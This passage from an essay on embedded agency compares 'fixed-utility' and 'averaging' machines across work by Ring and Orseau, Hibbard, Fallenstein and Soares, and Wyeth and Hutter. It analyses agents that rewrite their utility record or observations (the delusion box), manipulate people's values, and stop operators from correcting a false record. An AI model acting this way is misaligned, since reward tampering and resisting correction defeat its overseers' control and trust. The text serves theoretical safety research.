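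A fixed-utility machine doesn't face this question, because it can use its utility function without having to find that function, or any later one, in the world. To evaluate the faulty edit, it only has to predict that the edited machine will make 500 more paperclips. The difficulty is therefore much worse for an averaging machine, though machines that try to learn what people value have a similar one. Demski and Garrabrant note that these value-learning machines have to identify the humans in their world, and that fairly good object recognition may not be enough.

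### Changing the record but not the behaviour

If the machine relies on a stored record of its utility function, it can raise its average without changing anything else it does. Suppose it finds that its planning program never reads the record. It could write a utility function into the record that assigns 20,000 to every possible world, then make paperclips as before. With equal weights, its average would be (1000 + 20,000)/2 = 10,500 utils, compared with 1000 if it left the record alone.

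Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a similar temptation. They gave agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They considered four agents, all based on AIXI, and argued that three of them would use the box:

- An agent that seeks reward sets its reward to the maximum.
- An agent with a goal defined by what it observes produces the observations that count as success.
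- An agent that seeks correct predictions feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

The fourth agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Ring and Orseau argue that the best version of this agent won't consistently use the box, because that would stop it from learning about the world outside.

The reward-seeking agent starts to use the box by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold is about 67% if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9. An agent that is doing badly at its intended task therefore needs less evidence to start deceiving itself.

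Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. An agent that already gives itself the maximum reward can lose reward only if it is changed into a program that doesn't. In a simplified case where the only alternative program gets no reward, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. They argue for most of these claims without formally proving them. The averaging machine would have a similar reason to stop its operators from correcting the false record.

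Demski and Garrabrant describe Daniel Dewey's remedy, in which the agent judges its plans by its present utility function, as a fixed-utility machine does. An averaging machine gives that function only its present self's share of the weight, and the rest goes to whatever function it expects to find in the record later. This difficulty therefore also affects the averaging machine more. Inferring utilities from behaviour instead would remove the incentive to falsify the record, but the designers would then have to supply the scale themselves.

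### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

An embedded agent also has to predict how its own abilities will change. In ordinary planning, the value of an action is the utility it brings next plus the discounted value of the best action after that. A machine can't do this calculation for a future in which it has a faster computer, because it would need the faster computer now.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposed an agent that learns from its past instead. At time t it goes back to each earlier step i and works out how much discounted utility followed:

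ov_t(i) = [Σ γ^(j−i) × u(h_j)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The sum runs over the steps j from i to t, where h_j is the history up to step j and γ again discounts later steps. The division makes short and long stretches comparable. The agent adds these values to its record of observations and looks for the program that best explains the whole record, favoring shorter programs. This program is a single model of the agent and its environment. The agent uses it to predict the value of each possible next act and takes the act with the highest prediction.

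This method assumes nothing about the agent's future form. Hibbard compares it with chess programs, whose ratings rise in a fairly regular way with the number of moves they look ahead, so we can predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

Hibbard wants the utility function to reflect human values, so he has to choose between people's current values and their later ones. If the agent scores each act by the values people held just before the act, it can follow their values as they change, but it also learns that making people easier to please leads to higher scores. If the agent scores every act by people's values at one chosen time, it has no such incentive, but the design then has to move that time forward periodically. Because the agent makes each choice as if the time were fixed, it may decide to delete the updating step.

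His solution is to score acts by the values people held just before them and add a test. For each past act, the agent scores the events that followed, once by people's values before the act and once by their values at some later time. If the second score is higher, the act made people easier to please. The strictest version of the test gives the act a value of 0 if the second score is higher for any later time, while a milder version does so only if it is higher on average. The agent still has to generalise correctly from its past acts to new ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

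We can try the strict test on the averaging machine by scoring the same world with its old and new utility functions.

| Change | Old function's score | New function's score | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record, 20,000 for every world | 1000 | 20,000 | No |
| Staple goal at 10 utils per staple | 500 | 5000 | No |
| Staple goal at 1 util per staple | 500 | 500 | Yes |

The test stops the machine from falsifying its record, but it also rules out the only staple goal in the table that the machine would accept. This happens whatever the numbers are, because if the new function's score is no higher than the old one's, their average can't be higher than the old one's score. The machine will accept a change only if a fixed-utility machine would too. Hibbard's agent avoids this problem because it is meant to serve human values from the start and doesn't need a higher score to follow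 them.

### Predicting a later self

The averaging machine also has to predict what its later self will do, and the later self may be able to read the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of problem to mapping a road while it is being built by people who will look at the map and make sure it is wrong.

Suppose the paperclip machine believes the staple-maker may melt down its paperclips to make staples, so it hides them in one of two cupboards. If the staple-maker can read the machine's memory, it will look in whichever cupboard the machine predicted it would ignore, so any definite prediction will be wrong. The machine's best option is to choose a cupboard at random, so that its memory contains nothing useful until the paperclips are hidden, and to keep no record of the choice afterwards.

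Researchers have extended this idea with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer can. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle, and it answers randomly where a definite answer would create a paradox. Agents with such an oracle can predict one another without falling into an infinite loop, though they need unlimited computing power.

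Any embedded agent may have to predict others that are predicting it. An averaging machine is also more likely than a fixed-utility machine to face this problem with its own successor, because a fixed-utility machine has no reason to hide paperclips from a successor with the same goal.

A machine can have just as much trouble predicting its own present choice. If it is certain that it won't switch goals, the probability of switching is 0, so the probability of any state given a switch is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant show that a machine that reasons by formal proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Their machine can take $5 or $10, has the goal of getting as much money as possible, and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. The problem arises with the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

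1. If the machine finds a proof of this statement, it will take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the machine can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a statement is true if provable, we can prove the statement itself.

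Given enough time, the machine finds the proof and takes the $5. Making the machine somewhat uncertain about its own hardware often doesn't help. If it sometimes acts at random, it can learn what its other options lead to, but an act may have different consequences when it is random than when it is deliberate. For example, an employer might forgive a security guard who steals once by accident but won't hire one who steals as a policy. These difficulties affect fixed-utility and averaging machines equally.

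### Trusting a smarter successor

If a machine could predict everything a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection*. They conclude that the machine must reason about its successor abstractly, and that the usual expected utility framework doesn't reflect this. Similarly, people plan a route to a new city without planning each step, and trust themselves to work out the rest.

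*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines how such trust could work in a machine that relies on proofs. The machine has a safe default action. A clever but untrusted component may suggest a different action, which the machine takes only if the component supplies a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

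Now suppose the suggested action is to build a successor of the same design. The machine can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of logic, the machine has to prove that the system is consistent, meaning that it will never prove a falsehood like 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the machine can't approve even an obviously safe successor in this way. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

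Simply adding the assumption that a machine trusts its later selves leads to a different failure. Suppose the machine wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that waiting longer is fine, so the button will get pressed either way. So it waits, every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An averaging machine that trusted its successors to accept a correction might put off accepting it for the same reason.

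There are several partial solutions. A machine can use a stronger system of logic than its successor's, but each rewrite uses up a level, so a machine that starts seven levels up can approve only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of systems that allows any number of rewrites. Each system can trust the next about a limited class of statements, such as that the machine won't destroy the world before any given time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

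All of this applies to fixed-utility machines, but if such a machine's successor has the same goal, a proof that the successor will do well by its own utility function also proves that it will do well by the machine's. This isn't true of an averaging machine. Suppose the present self has a weight of 8/9, so that the machine is indifferent to the 10-util staple goal. The successor then discovers that melting down the 500 old paperclips would give it 50 extra staples. This would raise the staple utility from 5000 to 5500 but lower the aggregate from 1000 to 5500/9, or about 611. The machine therefore has to predict the side effects of its successor's plans in more detail, and the Vingean principle limits how far it can do this.

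### Recent work on agents that predict themselves

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way to make AIXI treat itself as part of the world. The paper's "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions by the same method as its observations, as if a single program might produce both. Researchers had generally assumed that this approach would fail, but hadn't proved it.

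Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on a simple environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI can learn this rule whatever actions it takes. But they proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards 0. The actions affect how much weight joint AIXI gives each hypothesis, so an adversary who chose them could keep misleading it.

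AIXI's method of prediction can leave some probability unassigned. More encouragingly, they also proved that if joint AIXI rescales its predictions to add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any environment that contains no randomness, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It is not known whether a similar result holds for random environments. The first result also doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce a misleading sequence.

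Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is more promising. This agent belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so it has no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's. An ordinary computer could also approximate it increasingly well over time. They acknowledge that the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

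*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the same problem of agents whose hypotheses must include the agents themselves. It defines a predictor over a very broad class of possible universes, some of which contain agents that use this same predictor. It proves that such predictors exist, so an agent using one can model a universe containing agents like itself without contradiction.

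Others have worked on the logic of self-trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that avoid this. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring a self-modifying program to supply a proof with each modification. Engineers could then prove that the whole system has certain properties even as its code changes.

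These results solve at most half of the problem for an averaging machine. In Wyeth and Hutter's model, the agent's observations include its reward, so an agent that can predict its observations can predict its reward. An averaging machine must predict both what its successor will do and which utility function will score the result.

### How much a state has to describe

Pettigrew avoids partition sensitivity by requiring each state to specify everything that any possible self cares about. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it may be unable to represent even one such state, let alone assign a probability to each of them.

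An agent that is part of the world it models has trouble even if it has one fixed goal. The usual guarantees for learning by Bayes' theorem assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Without this assumption, the agent can still predict almost as well as its best hypothesis. If that hypothesis started with a probability of 1/1024, the agent's total log loss is at most 10 bits more than the hypothesis's. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and that it may misidentify what causes what. An agent can also know the laws of its world but lack the time to work out their consequences.

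An averaging machine has more to describe. Suppose its operators might install any of 20 goals, each of which depends on a different yes-or-no fact. Describing all 20 facts together takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. But the machine can consider each goal separately, because if the operators install a particular goal, only the present self and the self with that goal count. If the present goal depends on one further fact, each new goal requires four cases, for a total of 80.

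This shortcut works only for goals the machine can already describe. People and machines usually think in terms of large objects such as tables and paperclips, and a better theory of the world may not contain the things they value. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis. A fixed-utility machine faces this problem only with its own goal. An averaging machine may also have a successor that values something the present machine has no concept of, such as a material nobody has discovered yet. The present machine can't apply that successor's utility function to its own states, because those states don't include the material.

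The machine could use Hibbard's method to predict the successor's score directly, without describing what the score is about. If past changes of goal had usually led to scores of around 5000, it could expect about 5000 from the next one. But it would then be predicting a number in a record, which would again give it a reason to falsify the record.
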